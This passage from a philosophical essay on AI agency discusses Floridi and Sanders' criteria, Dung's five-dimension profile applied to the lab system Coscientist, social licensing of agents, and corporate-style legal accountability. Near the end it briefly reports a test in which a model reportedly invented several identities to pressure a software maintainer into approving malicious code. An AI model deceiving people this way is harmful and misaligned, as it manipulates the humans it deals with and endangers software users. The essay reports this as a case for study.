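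This is a little unfair to Floridi and Sanders, who used the earthquake to show that the definition was too coarse for moral questions. They went on to ask whether a system interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. A thermostat fails the last two tests, and an earthquake fails the third because it can't learn. But a spam filter that retrains itself every night might pass all three, and almost any company would.

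Programs can now write a competent letter or legal summary without understanding it, work that until recently usually needed someone who did. "Agency without intelligence" draws attention to this change, but we can describe it without attributing agency to the program. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse the phrase and call language models collective intelligence without agency, because the models' abilities come from what a great many people wrote.

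Floridi and Sanders separated accountability from responsibility. In their view, an artificial agent that does harm is accountable, so people may modify, disconnect or delete it, but it isn't responsible in the sense of deserving blame. This avoids blaming a spam filter, but it is a weak form of accountability, because an engineer can also adjust, disconnect or scrap a faulty valve.

### Scoring a robot chemist

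*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) divides agency into five dimensions and gives each system a profile, without having to rank every system by its overall agency. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on the other four dimensions.

Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and colleagues built in 2023, is a good test case because it acts outside the computer. It connects a language model to web search and laboratory equipment. As van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe it, a person told the system to perform a Suzuki reaction, a standard way of joining carbon-based molecules, using the available reagents. It searched the web for the best conditions and ran the reaction in a laboratory. When its code for a heating device failed, it looked up the documentation and corrected the code. Under Dung's criteria, Coscientist and a bank score roughly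 as follows.

| Dimension | What it involves | Coscientist | A bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking the same state in different situations and despite disturbances | Yes, within a task | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without outside intervention and, at a high level, learning and developing new goals | Low, since it needs a prompt and then works alone | High |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Fairly high, though people moved the sample plates | High, if its staff are part of it |
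| Planning | A learned sensitivity to steps that are useful only for later ones, over longer or shorter periods | Some, over one experiment | High, over years |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise or endorse them | Unproven | List and Velasquez would disagree |

The profile is more informative than a yes or no because it shows, for example, that connecting a model to a laboratory raised its efficacy but gave it no new ability to reflect on its reasons. That combination should worry anyone who supervises the system, because the system can do more damage and is no better at explaining itself. The planning score is less certain, since Dung, like Butlin, counts only instrumental steps that a system has learned to take, and Coscientist's instructions listed its tools and explained how to use them.

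But the old dispute returns in the last row, intentionality. Dung assumes that acting for reasons doesn't require consciousness and admits that this is controversial. Giving intentionality its own row won't persuade someone who thinks a bank has intentions only through its employees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that having some of an agent's qualities is still categorically different from being an agent.

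*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) draws on Dung's dimensions and calls medical systems "agentic" rather than "agents" because the adjective is more flexible. The change in wording becomes useful when a hospital says which dimension it means, for instance by stating that a system can order a drug without a doctor's approval.

Dung's five scores don't show who should be held responsible for a botched experiment either. He proposes no total above which a system becomes responsible, and such a threshold would be strange, because better equipment could then make Coscientist responsible without changing how it makes decisions.

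### Who gets to license an agent

The sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues ask "under which conditions do people start treating AI systems as agents", rather than what agency really is. They call this process social licensing. In one of their studies, some, but not all, of the people who had chatted with a language model afterwards thought of it as something like an agent. Timaite and Castelle quote Anicker's question with approval in *Agents without Agency*, but go further and say that agency is only ever an attribution that people make in a particular social setting. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", which, if right, means there is no point in filling in Dung's table.

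This approach explains a good deal about companies, which became legal agents because legislatures and courts gave them that status. It also explains Air Canada's defence. The airline in effect asked the tribunal to license its chatbot as a separate agent, and the tribunal refused. Justice Kerr's public test for a decision is similar, since it depends on how things look to other people.

Its weakness is that it can't show that a licence was a mistake. In 1386 a court in the Norman town of Falaise tried and hanged a sow for killing a child. A sociologist can explain why people there treated the sow as a culprit. But saying they were wrong requires some view of what pigs can understand, which brings back the question Anicker and his colleagues set aside. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this approach for much the same reason, arguing that social convention can't settle what a system is.

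Timaite and Castelle warn that developers gain if the public comes to see models as agents, because people may then blame the model instead of the company. Fourie worries more about acts that nobody can trace to a particular person. His example is a test in which, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented several identities and tried to get the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code. He proposes separating legal from moral agency, so that the law could one day treat an AI system as able to acquire and break duties without anyone having to claim that it has a conscience.

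Companies are the obvious precedent for treating an AI system as an agent, but a company can answer for what it does partly because it has directors whom a court can question, records it must keep, and money it can lose. Shell companies show how hard it is to hold a company to account without these. If an AI system had legal standing but no assets, the people it harmed could sue it but collect nothing, and its developer could claim that the act was the system's and not its own.
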